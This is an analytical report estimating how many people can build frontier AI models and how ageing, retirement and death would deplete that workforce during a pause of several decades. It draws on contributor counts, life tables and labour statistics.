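# How a multi-decade AI pause would shrink the workforce able to build frontier AI

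## What a long pause would do to the people who build AI

The people who build artificial intelligence (AI) would all grow older during a long pause. An engineer who is 32 when the world stops developing more powerful AI would be 42 after ten years and could probably return to her old job. After thirty years she would be 62 and would have spent most of her working life on something else. After fifty years, when she would be 82, she may well be dead.

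Her old job was building frontier models. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, trained with very large amounts of computing. Claude, GPT and Gemini are the best-known families. Training means adjusting billions of numbers, the *model weights*, until the model predicts text well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model again. A *frontier builder* has hands-on experience designing, training or scaling a frontier model. Most people who work with AI are not frontier builders. A programmer who writes an app on top of Claude, for example, doesn't need to know how Anthropic trained it.

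A *pause* is an enforced halt to developing more capable general AI. It may still allow existing models to run, so people could use AI at work every day even though nobody could legally train a more capable model.

### Why a halt might last for decades

The longest proposed halts come from people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) under which the United States and China would lead a halt lasting "potentially decades". They think alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, is probably hard, and that even a good solution would be hard to trust quickly. They write that a five-year pause might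 cut the risk a lot but might also fall short, and that governments would want years anyway to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. They would therefore plan for a halt of decades, without forecasting that it will last that long, and let leaders end it early.

Other plans differ in how long they would last and what work they would leave for AI developers. *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, contains measures meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to the senator's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The pause would have no fixed end date and could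 last one year or twenty.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a milder scenario, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 but companies keep working. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, described development spread over "maybe a decade or so". Under that plan, AI developers would keep building slowly and train their successors, so an ageing workforce is mainly a problem under a full halt.

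Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist today. But suppose governments did halt the work for thirty years and then wanted to resume it. Papers and files would survive if someone looked after them. If some of the know-how exists only in people's heads, however, the ability to restart would gradually be lost even if nobody destroyed anything. Some scholars have argued similarly that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons. How far that argument applies to AI depends on what frontier builders know that the files do not contain.

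### What builders know

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into writing. It makes up a substantial part of expertise in fields such as manufacturing and drug discovery, according to *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). People who train large models say that their work also takes practice, even though the field publishes so much. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long guide from Hugging Face, which trains and hosts open models, calls it a "learning-by-doing discipline" in which a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year. A full halt would end this practice for frontier teams because they would train no models.

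At least four practical skills go into a large training run. The first is preparing the data. Developers feed a model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and somebody has to choose them. Intuition is a poor guide to that choice. Hugging Face notes that scientific papers can make small models worse, even though they look like ideal training data. A university in Abu Dhabi generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for K2-Horizon, its family of open models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that open releases disclose the pipelines behind such data less often than any other part of the work.

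Builders must also keep the run stable. During training they watch the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, which should fall smoothly but sometimes jumps. The loss of the K2 team's largest model, with 375 billion parameters, jumped so often that the team went back past the latest saved copy of the model to an earlier one 40 times. In one episode the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The software kept resuming from step 199,500, and each time the loss jumped again at nearly the same place. Going back to step 196,000 fixed it. The problem then reappeared about a thousand steps further on, and the software restarted from the same saved copy more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got past it. The team could have programmed a limit on such loops but chose not to, so that an engineer would look at the run after repeated failures and decide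 how far to rewind, a decision for which the team gives no formula.

Hardware also fails all the time at this scale. The K2 team treats automatic restarts as routine. When Hugging Face trained on 384 chips, each replacement machine needed an hour and a half to copy the training data, so the team began keeping a spare machine with the data already loaded. Other faults are harder to notice. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports tests in which one faulty machine consistently corrupted the calculations while its loss curve stayed identical to that of a healthy machine. An engineer has to suspect such a fault before any symptom appears in the loss.

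Finally, builders choose which experiments to run. Running a full-size model many times costs too much, so teams test ideas on small models and bet that the results will hold at scale. The K2 team, for instance, had to decide how much text its largest model should process at each training step. On three small models, halving the amount lowered the training loss by between 2.7 and 5.1 percent. On text held back for checking, the gain was 1.1 percent for one model and 0.4 percent for another, and the third did slightly worse. The team halved the amount for the big run, which was a reasonable reading of noisy results, but a different team might have concluded that halving made no real difference.

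Published papers tend to leave out the faults that nearly spoiled a training run. In *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, a lecture at CERN, Lewis Tunstall complains that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. The guide from his company, Hugging Face, describes one such fault. While the company was training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the logs looked normal for two days, with the loss falling and the test scores rising. But at about 1 trillion tokens, the engineers compared the model with saved copies of its predecessor, which was little more than half the size, and found that the new model was doing worse than the old one had at the same stage.

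The team had tested nearly every change except the code that split the model across two chips, so they suspected that code. They trained a smaller model with and without the split, and the split version was consistently worse. The code was giving both chips the same random seed, so the two halves of the model started with correlated weights. The team found the bug within a day of noticing the gap and fixed it with a couple of lines of code, but they had to restart the run from the beginning. A newcomer looking at the same dashboard would have seen a healthy run. The team had also drawn on past experience with an earlier fault, when the loss looked oddly noisy and the pattern "rang a bell" from a bug they had seen a few years before.

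The SmolLM3 example has limits. The model is tiny by frontier standards, and the seed bug stopped being tacit knowledge when Hugging Face described it. The *written record* (papers, code, training logs, manuals and recorded talks) can also be much fuller than it used to be. The K2 team released 380 intermediate copies of its models and the logs of 58 training runs. Language models may help draw out more of what experts know, as *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* proposes. Still, the K2 team observes that even developers who publish their weights rarely release the data and decisions behind them. Even with full logs, a reader would still have to recognise which old fault resembles the new one.

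### Four counts of the people who remain

Suppose that thirty years into a pause an official asks how many frontier builders are left. There are at least four honest answers, and they could differ widely:

1. the number who are alive;
2. the number who are of working age;
3. the number who still do related work;
4. the number who could do the old job well.

The engineer from the opening is 62 by then. Suppose she has spent the pause keeping existing models running for a hospital chain. She is alive, of working age, and in a job related to her old one. But she last decided how far to rewind a failing run when she was 32, and nobody knows whether she still could. A former colleague who became a schoolteacher in the second year would have dropped out of the count of related workers at once, but might have remained a very good builder for years afterwards. A third, aged 72, might be past working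 age and still be the best person in the country to ask. So each count is not simply a subset of the one before it, and a person can still be able to build frontier AI without being of working age or in related work.

They also differ in how easy they are to measure. Death rates and birth dates are enough for the first two, and job histories or surveys would give the third. The fourth is the one that matters for a restart, but nobody could measure it during a pause, because the only real test of the skill is a large training run, which the pause forbids.

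Building frontier AI again could mean repeating a training recipe from 2026 or designing a model that goes beyond it, which is harder. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* similarly distinguishes retrieving what experts already know from expertise in the strict sense, such as an engineer's work on a technology that does not yet exist. A country that restarted after thirty years would probably need both kinds of work, since its chips and software would have changed in the meantime.

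A *recallable builder* is a frontier builder who has left the work but is alive, able and willing to return. Some former builders would be unwilling. Someone who left a laboratory at 32 and has heard for thirty years that the work endangered everyone may not want to go back at 62.

To follow any of these counts over time, it helps to begin with a *closed cohort*, a fixed group of people whom researchers track without adding newcomers. The *attrition rate* is the share of those remaining who leave the group in a year. If the cohort starts with $N_0$ people and a constant share $a$ leaves every year, the number left after $t$ years is

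$$N(t) = N_0(1-a)^t$$

At an attrition rate of 5 percent a year, a cohort of 1,000 shrinks to about 599 after ten years, 358 after twenty, 215 after thirty and 77 after fifty. The 5 percent is only illustrative. Because the rate applies to those who remain, the yearly loss falls from 50 people in the first year to about 32 in the tenth. Real rates would vary over time. Many people would change jobs soon after the pause began, retirements would come in a wave some decades later, and deaths would become more common as the group aged. The rate also depends on what counts as leaving. Of a thousand engineers in their thirties, very few would die within ten years, but most could move to other careers.

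### Why attrition cuts both ways

The loss of builders is partly good news for a government that wants the halt to hold. Scher and colleagues worry that a country that broke the treaty could move quickly because the chips would still exist. They estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. Their argument is about hardware, but experienced people are an input too, and a violator who had to train engineers from scratch would lose time and make mistakes. The workforce's small size also makes it easier to monitor, since inspectors can interview the researchers themselves.

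The protection would be uneven, because builders in countries that obeyed the rules would lose their skill while those in a secret state project would stay in practice. Scher and colleagues list secret state-backed projects among the ways their treaty could fail. They foresee that leaders might one day weigh the danger of such a project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. By then, the countries that had complied could lack the skill to build it.

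The loss of experienced engineers would also hamper a permitted restart. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems and a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution. Such a project would need people who have seen training go wrong without obvious signs. The seed bug wasted some of Hugging Face's computing time. In a model whose makers feared losing control of it, a fault that left the loss curve looking normal could do much more harm, and engineers who had been misled by such a fault before would be the most likely to suspect one.

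Governments could not easily keep one effect without the other. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which offered peaceful work to Soviet researchers who might otherwise have gone on developing nuclear weapons. A similar program would give AI builders less reason to sell their skills to a violator. But if the new work were close enough to their old jobs, it would also keep them ready for a restart, whoever ordered it.

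The effect of losing experienced people depends on how many remain compared with the *minimum team*, the smallest number with whom a frontier project could restart. If a country has many times that number, losing half of them changes little. A careful project would probably run short of people sooner than a reckless one, because it needs experienced people to check the work as well as to do it. In that case, attrition would make a safe restart difficult some years before it made a dangerous one impossible.

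## How many people can build a frontier model

Nobody keeps a register of frontier builders. Estimates of the AI workforce range from fewer than 150 people worldwide who could run a whole frontier project to nearly 28 million Americans in occupations that researchers once classed as AI work, whether or not they build anything. The estimates differ mainly because they cover different groups. Frontier builders are a much smaller group than the 28 million, so it is easiest to start with the lowest figure and work outwards.

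### People who could lead a project

The lowest estimate comes from David Luan, who led research and engineering at OpenAI when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, later ran Google's work on large language models, and headed an AI research lab at Amazon when he gave the estimate in August 2025. In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, the journalist Alex Heath asked him how many people in the world could conceive and train an entire frontier model. Luan said he would trust probably "sub-150" people with "a giant dollar amount of compute". He thought another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a project that already had enough of those 150, and put the total at probably less than 1,000.

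Luan also explained that frontier teams stay small because everyone training a model works on the same set of weights, so adding people adds interference. On a word processor, one engineer can write the save feature while another handles cloud storage, and they hardly need to talk. On a frontier model, what one engineer does in pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, can change how well a colleague's fine-tuning works months later, or how fast the finished model runs. Luan would therefore rather have 10 of the best people than 100 average ones. It also helps to have people who understand the whole process.

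This is one man's guess, and he didn't explain how he reached it. He has worked inside two of the leading companies, but he also had reasons to guess low. GeekWire describes his Amazon lab as a small, focused research group, and he told Heath that tiny teams with lots of computing power were the right approach. He may also know less about China, where DeepSeek, by his own account, surprised the world. Still, the figure is believable, since 150 people spread across OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI, Amazon, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI would be about 17 per company. Scher and colleagues also write that a group "likely numbering in the hundreds" is critical to frontier development, but they cite the same interview, so their figure adds no independent support.

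Luan said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. That suggests the group able to build frontier models is small largely because few people have had the chance to join it. Nobody would get that chance during a full halt.

### People whom the developers credit

Most people who build frontier models never lead a project. Scher and colleagues counted them by adding up the contributors that six developers each named for one model.

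| Model | Developer | People named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 |
| Total | | 2,708 |

Scher and colleagues rounded the total up to about 5,000 because Anthropic and xAI publish too little for a similar count, and other companies may also have capable staff. They call this a conservative estimate. They wanted to know whether inspectors could keep track of the world's top AI researchers, so it was safer to guess too high. For estimating how soon the skill would run out, it is safer to guess too low, because a high figure would overstate how many people have it.

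The total of 2,708 is too high in some ways. Scher and colleagues count every name equally, so a person who spent two weeks on safety tests counts as much as the engineer who decided when to restart training from an earlier checkpoint. Google named nearly seven times as many people as Moonshot AI, probably in part because it gives credit more generously. Someone who moved from Google to OpenAI between Gemini 1.5 and GPT-5 could also appear twice.

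The count is too low in other ways. It leaves out whole companies, and a list for one model leaves out people who built earlier models and then left. Luan, for example, helped build GPT-3 and ran the team behind PaLM, one of Google's earlier large models, but he worked for none of these six companies when they released the models in the table. He is a frontier builder by any sensible definition, and he would be one of the first people to call after a pause.

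Nobody has measured the size of these errors, but they bias the count in opposite directions, so 2,708 is a fair guess at the number of frontier builders in mid-2025. The rounded figure of 5,000 is better understood as the technical staff of the top AI companies, which is how Scher and colleagues describe it.

### Wider counts

Scher and colleagues also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, but they don't explain how they reached the figure. Attendees include students, academics and people who work on small specialised models. Few universities can afford the thousands of chips that frontier training takes, so a doctoral student who presents a paper at one of these conferences may understand the theory very well but never have seen a large training run fail. The figure also leaves out people who build frontier models but don't attend.

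A better-documented count covers American workers. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, estimate that about 519,000 people in the United States were designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling or deploying AI systems in March 2026. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and they reached the number in four steps:

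1. Experts read 1,023 job adverts and marked 230 of them as AI development jobs.
2. The researchers wrote more than 60 rules for spotting such jobs, some based on keywords and some on questions to a language model. Software combined the rules into rough labels for 50,000 adverts, which the researchers used to train a classifier.
3. They ran the classifier on about 485 million American job adverts from January 2010 to February 2026, and it picked out 1.6 million.
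4. For each occupation, they multiplied the share of adverts that were for AI development by the number of people employed, then added up the results.

About 52 percent of adverts for data scientists were for AI development, for example, so roughly half of all working data scientists would count if existing jobs match advertised ones. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption directly for AI jobs. It could easily fail in a fast-growing field, since adverts describe the jobs companies want to fill now, while many employees took their jobs years ago.

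The classifier adds some uncertainty too. In a test on 108 adverts, it found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs but also wrongly flagged 7 of the other 63. Because AI development accounted for only about 0.8 percent of all adverts in 2025, even a small rate of false alarms among the rest could inflate the count a lot. Most ordinary adverts, such as those for nurses or lorry drivers, are presumably much easier to rule out than those in the test, but 108 adverts are too few to establish how often the classifier would wrongly flag them.

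Even if this count were perfectly accurate, it would include far more people than could restart frontier development. CSET's definition covers people who build applications and the software around them, and some project managers. A programmer who writes an app on top of Claude would probably qualify. If 5,000 frontier builders all lived in the United States, they would make up about 1 percent of the 519,000. The 28 million figure comes from CSET's previous method, which counted whole occupations.

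A wider group of people supply the industry or know a little about AI. Scher and colleagues count 896,000 employees at ten large chip companies, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers. Chip workers don't train models, but a country that restarted AI development would need people to make its chips. Scher and colleagues also think that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. For example, about 4.8 million students have taken the computer scientist Andrew Ng's machine learning course. These people could not build a frontier model right away, but some of them might learn to.

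### How fast the pool is growing

The estimates closest to the frontier date from 2025, and the companies have grown a great deal since. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which draws on the company's registration filing. Its workforce thus grew about 2.7 times a year. It was already growing this fast in 2023, when The Information reported a rise from 85 employees to 300 within the year.

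OpenAI is larger but has grown more slowly. The Information reported that it had 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 later that year. StartupTalky's *OpenAI's 8,000 Hiring Plan in 2026*, a weaker source, says it had about 4,500 by early 2026. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says the company planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. OpenAI may have fallen short of that plan.

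Many of these employees don't work on training models. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs made up 31 percent of Anthropic's open roles and 28 percent of OpenAI's, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. Open roles are a poor guide to who already works there, but they suggest that a growing share of new staff work in sales. The companies also employ lawyers, recruiters and accountants. If half the staff were technical, Anthropic would have about 2,650 technical employees and OpenAI, at its planned size, about 4,000. Together they would exceed the 5,000 that Scher and colleagues allowed for the whole industry in 2025.

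Comparable figures for Google and the Chinese laboratories are harder to get. Epoch AI counts only the main AI division at companies like Google, and warns that the result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's headcount, which includes many support staff whose jobs Google would handle outside that division. It omits Alibaba because so little data is available. For China, the contributor lists are more useful than headcounts. The three Chinese developers named 544 people between them, about a fifth of the total.

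The number of frontier builders has probably grown more slowly than the companies' total staff. A laboratory can double its staff in a year without doubling its number of large training runs, and Luan expects crowding to limit how many people can work on the best-funded projects. For the wider field, The State of AI cites an estimate by the property firm CBRE that the United States and Canada had 751,000 "AI-skilled" workers in June 2026, up 45 percent in a year. CBRE relies on self-reported LinkedIn profiles, so some of that growth may be people adding a fashionable skill. A reasonable guess is that the number of frontier builders grows by 50 to 100 percent a year.

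Because the pool has grown so fast, most of its members are new to the work. At least 82 percent of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024. In a pool that doubles every year, at least half the members have less than a year's experience. These newcomers would count as frontier builders if a pause began tomorrow, but many would have seen only one large training run, or part of one.

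### The smallest team that could restart

If the shorter contributor lists are fairly complete, a team of 200 can build a model close to the frontier, and the minimum may be smaller. DeepSeek named 199 people for DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues still considered near the state of the art in August 2025. Alibaba and Moonshot AI named even fewer.

The minimum could be much smaller than that, because the lists show how many people took part, and a company in a race will put more people on a project than it needs. The lists also include beginners (DeepSeek hired many researchers early in their careers), whereas the minimum counts only experienced people. Luan says that junior staff, and recruits from physics or quantitative finance, make a big difference very quickly when they work alongside "a couple of folks" who have learned the lessons of earlier training runs.

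However, the Chinese teams had a lot of help from people who aren't on any list. They used chips and software from other suppliers, some of which might no longer exist after a thirty-year pause. They could also read their rivals' papers, and they were catching up with models that others had already built. The teams were also in practice, and a group of 199 people who last trained a model thirty years ago, when they were 32, would be much weaker.

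Author counts mix all this together, so it may be better to start from the jobs that need experience, of which there are at least six. Four are the work on data, stability, hardware and experiments. The fifth is fine-tuning the model and training it further by reinforcement learning, in which it gets rewards for good answers. The sixth is making the finished model run fast.

With three experienced people for each job, a project would need 18, or about 20, and would have little cover if somebody fell ill. Training runs can last for months and go wrong at night, so a careful project might want eight people for each job, enough to work in shifts and check one another's decisions. That makes about 50 people. If nearly everyone on a list like DeepSeek's had to be experienced, the minimum would be about 200.

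Low, middle and high estimates of the minimum number of experienced people needed to build a frontier model are 20, 50 and 200. These are rough because companies have no reason to find out how few they could manage with. The middle estimate assumes that the project can recruit plenty of able beginners and that its veterans still remember how to do the work.

### Three starting pools

If a pause begins at the end of 2026, a low estimate of the starting pool is 1,000 frontier builders. This counts only people whom Luan would trust to lead a project or would call extremely valuable on one. These two groups totaled about 650 people in August 2025 and would reach about 1,100 by December 2026 if they grew by 50% a year. Luan expects crowding to slow that growth, so 1,000 seems close enough.

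The middle estimate is 5,000 people in December 2026. If the 2,708 names are a fair count for August 2025, growth by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year gives roughly 4,600 to 6,800 by then. The estimate is near the bottom of that range to make some allowance for people with minor roles. It happens to match the number Scher and colleagues gave for all technical staff in 2025, but it counts people with hands-on experience of frontier models, more than a year later.

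The high estimate is 15,000, which is closer to the whole technical staff of the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would supply about 6,650 if half their employees were technical and OpenAI met its hiring target. The remaining people, a little over 8,000, would come from Google, Meta, xAI, the Chinese laboratories, smaller developers and those who have left the field. Many of the 15,000 work on products or security and have never worked on a large training run, so the figure is best treated as an upper limit.

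If the pause started later, the pool would be larger and take longer to deplete. At the same growth rates, the middle estimate would rise to between 7,500 and 10,000 people by the end of 2027.

All three estimates cover the whole world, but a restart would need a team in one place whose members were willing to work together. If Chinese laboratories employ about a fifth of the builders, as the contributor lists suggest, China would have about 1,000 in the middle case and 200 in the low case. The high estimate of the minimum team is at least 200, so in the low case China could have too few people even before anyone retired.

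## How old the builders are, and when they would retire or die

The most detailed age profile of a frontier team covers the 87 people whom OpenAI credited with ChatGPT in late 2022. Their average age was 32. The research arm of Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that trains large models, published the figure in February 2023 in AMiner's *ChatGPT team background research report*. Huang (2023) repeated it in a news article, *Analyzing the research power behind ChatGPT*, which Jeffrey Ding translated into English for his newsletter on Chinese AI.

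AMiner counted 28 people in their twenties, 50 in their thirties, 3 in their forties, none in their fifties and 1 aged 60 or over. It had no age for the other 5. About 95 percent of those with a known age were under 40.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. AMiner cites its own database for the ages and doesn't explain how it worked them out. Many could be estimates from graduation dates, which would be wrong for anyone who started university late. In a legal notice at the end, AMiner warns that the data come from automatic analysis and may contain errors. The list also covers only one team at one company almost four years ago, and includes a few product staff. Those 87 people would now average about 36.

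Evidence on other developers is thinner. MiniMax, a Shanghai company that trains its own large models, had 385 employees in September 2025, with an average age of 29, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Nearly 74 percent of them worked in research and development, but the average age is for all employees. In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Their main findings cover citations, employers and time spent in the United States, but not age.

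Publication records offer an indirect check. Researchers sometimes measure "academic age", the number of years since a person's first paper. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), academic age peaked at seven or eight years for authors of AI papers written entirely by company researchers. If people publish their first paper at about 24, the typical author was 31 or 32, which fits the ChatGPT figure well. However, the company authors fell into two clusters, one about 5 years into their careers and the other nearly 18 years in. On the same assumption, the senior cluster would be about 42, so the field has more people in their forties than the ChatGPT list suggests. (These are authors of AI papers in general, and many of them will never have worked on a frontier model.)

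### Technology workers in general are older

National statistics give higher ages because they cover far more people. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* puts the median age in 2024 at 42.2 for all American workers, 40.7 for computer and mathematical jobs and 38.8 for software developers. Richardson and Nezaj's *Data scientists* puts the median for data scientists at 39 in March 2026, based on the payroll records of more than 10,000 people.

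The closest official category to a laboratory researcher is "computer and information research scientist". The Bureau counted only 36,000 of them, too few for it to publish a median age, but 18,000 were under 35, so the median must be close to 35. Data USA's *Computer and information research scientists* gives an average of 38.1 for the same year. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a few much older people can raise the average above the median. The category includes university and government scientists, who may well be older than the staff of AI companies.

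The builders may be ageing fast. The average age of employees at large public technology companies in the United States rose from 34.3 in January 2023 to 39.4 in July 2025, according to data from the pay-software company Pave that Quartz reported. At private companies it rose much less, from 35.1 to 36.6.

The average age at public companies rose by five years, but it would have risen by only two and a half if nobody had joined or left. The rise is partly explained by a fall in the share of staff aged 21 to 25, from 15.0 to 6.7 percent. The mix of companies in Pave's database may also have changed. In any case, most of these employees have nothing to do with training models, and their employers were hiring few beginners while the AI laboratories were growing very fast. Most of Anthropic's staff joined recently, so their ages depend on whom the company has hired lately.

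The laboratories may have been hiring older people too. *Tech used to be a mecca for young talent* (Burleigh, 2026) describes research from Harvard Business School and INSEAD which found that start-ups built around AI employ about 15 percent fewer entry-level workers than other start-ups and have a share of senior staff about 20 percent higher. Most of these start-ups use AI models rather than train frontier ones, but a company that can pay for the most experienced engineers in the industry will probably hire some people over 40.

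### An illustrative age profile

No available source gives the ages of today's frontier AI builders. The profile below is a guess based on the ages of the ChatGPT team, with some people moved into older groups to account for senior hires and the years that have passed.

| Age | ChatGPT team, early 2023 | Illustrative pool, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 34% | 25% |
| 30–39 | 61% | 50% |
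| 40–49 | 4% | 20% |
| 50 and over | 1% | 5% |

The average age in the illustrative pool is about 35, but it could easily be 32 or 39. An error of that size matters little for a ten-year pause, since nearly everyone would still be of working age, but it matters more for a thirty-year pause. For each year added to the average age, the group would reach retirement a year sooner.

Without newcomers, the builders' average age would be 45 after ten years and 65 after thirty, or slightly less because older members die sooner. A normal company keeps its average age steady by hiring graduates as older staff leave.

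### How many would die

Actuaries estimate survival with a *life table*. The table begins with 100,000 imaginary newborns and applies the actual death rate at each age to those who are still alive. If $l_x$ is the number alive at age $x$ and $q_x$ is the chance of dying within the next year, then

$$l_{x+1} = l_x(1-q_x)$$

In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses American death rates for 2023, 96,746 of 100,000 men are alive at 32. The chance that a man of that age dies within a year is 0.23 percent, so 96,523 reach 33. To find the chance that a 32-year-old man lives to 82, divide the number alive at 82 by the number alive at 32:

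$$\frac{l_{82}}{l_{32}} = \frac{44{,}998}{96{,}746} \approx 0.465$$

A man's annual risk of dying roughly doubles every decade in middle age and then rises faster. It is 0.34 percent at 42, 0.59 percent at 52, 1.3 percent at 62, 2.7 percent at 72 and 6.8 percent at 82. Women's risk is lower at each of these ages.

The official death rates cover the whole population, but frontier builders are unusually well educated and well paid. Such people tend to live longer. They are less likely to smoke or do dangerous work, and they can afford good medical care. A simple adjustment is to halve the death rate at every age. If all the death rates over some period fall to a fraction $r$ of their old level, the chance of surviving that period changes from $S$ to approximately $S^r$. Halving the rates therefore means taking the square root of $S$, which raises the man's chance of reaching 82 from 46.5 to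 68.2 percent.

The table follows a builder who is 32 when the pause begins.

| Years into the pause | Age | Man, official rates | Woman, official rates | Man, half the rates | Woman, half the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 97.3% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 52 | 93.2% | 96.3% | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| 30 | 62 | 85.3% | 91.3% | 92.4% | 95.5% |
| 40 | 72 | 70.8% | 81.2% | 84.2% | 90.1% |
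| 50 | 82 | 46.5% | 60.1% | 68.2% | 77.5% |

Halving the death rates is an assumption, but large groups of Americans already have rates about that low. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts the chance that a man of 30 lives to 80 at 53.8 percent for all American men and 72.5 percent for Asian American men. Halving the death rates for all men would give 73.4 percent, almost the same as the figure for Asian American men. This shows only that the adjusted figures are within the range seen today, and doesn't test the effects of education and income. The adjusted figures may be too optimistic for the oldest ages, because the advantage of richer people tends to shrink late in life.

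Both sources are *period* life tables, which use the death rates of a single year. A table for a real generation would need death rates for years that haven't happened yet, as Arias and colleagues explain. A builder who is 32 in 2026 will be 82 in 2076, and medicine will probably have improved by then. American life expectancy rose by 0.6 years between 2023 and 2024, mostly because fewer people died in accidents. The figures would also differ for builders in China and elsewhere.

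The share of the whole pool still alive depends on its mix of men and women as well as on age. Women made up 10 percent of the ChatGPT team and make up about 25 percent of American computer research scientists, according to Data USA, so one woman to four men is a reasonable middle figure. With half the official death rates, 98 percent of the illustrative pool would be alive after ten years, 96 percent after twenty, 90 percent after thirty, 79 percent after forty and 59 percent after fifty. At the full official rates, 81 percent would be alive after thirty years and 39 percent after fifty.

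Deaths would therefore shrink the workforce only slightly in the first three decades. If the pool starts at 5,000 people, about 4,500 would still be alive in 2056, but most would be around retirement age.

### When they would retire

If working age ends at 65, and leaving deaths aside, about 85 percent of the illustrative pool would still be of working age after twenty years and about half after thirty. After forty years the share would be close to zero, since only people who were under 25 at the start would qualify. The share falls this steeply because so many builders are nearly the same age.

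People do not all stop working at 65. The best American source for a more gradual estimate is a model that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses to predict job openings. It estimates *labour-force exits*, meaning people who stop working and stop looking for work. Retirement is the main reason for leaving at older ages, but the term also covers a parent who leaves to raise children and someone who becomes too ill to work. The BLS separately counts people who change occupation, such as an engineer who becomes a teacher.

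The model uses a survey that interviews the same people for four months, pauses for eight, and then interviews them for four more. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as having left the labour force if they were in it for all of the first four months and none of the last four. It counts them as having stayed if they were in it for all eight interview months, and drops everyone else. It then uses ten years of these records to estimate how the chance of leaving depends on a worker's age, sex, education, occupation and several other characteristics.

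In *What's behind occupational separations?* (2019), Andrew O'Bar of the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics works through the example of a woman aged 55 to 59 with a bachelor's degree and a full-time job in health care. Each characteristic raises or lowers a score, which comes to −2.145 for her. On a standard bell curve, 1.6 percent of the area lies below that point, so she has a 1.6 percent chance of leaving over nine months. Multiplying by 12/9 gives 2.1 percent a year.

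O'Bar then changes only her age and sex, which gives these yearly exit rates:

| Age | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 25–29 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 30–34 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| 35–39 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 40–44 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 45–49 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 50–54 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 55–59 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 60–64 | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| 65–69 | 7.7% | 8.0% |

The rates stay low from 30 to the early fifties and climb steeply after 60. That pattern probably holds for frontier builders too, but the exact percentages may not, because they all describe a full-time health worker with the same degree and other characteristics as the woman in the example. Her full-time job alone lowers her score by 0.36. Without that effect, her chance of leaving would be about 4.9 percent a year instead of 2.1. The BLS expected 4.7 percent of all American workers to leave each year between 2016 and 2026.

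O'Bar also puts the yearly exit rate for the same woman in a computer or mathematical job at 2.0 percent with a bachelor's or master's degree and 1.9 percent with a doctorate. These rates are close to her rate as a health worker, which is some evidence that the table isn't wildly wrong for people who work with computers.

A man of 32 who followed these rates and never returned after leaving the labour force would have about a 97 percent chance of still being in it at 42, 92 percent at 52 and 74 percent at 62, provided he lived that long. At 72 his chance would still be 37 percent, which is hard to believe. Many people cut their hours before they retire, and few would still work full time at 72 like the worker in the example.

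The same calculation for a woman gives 87 percent at 42 and 60 percent at 62. This probably exaggerates the loss, because it counts women who leave paid work in their thirties to look after children as permanently lost, and many of them return later.

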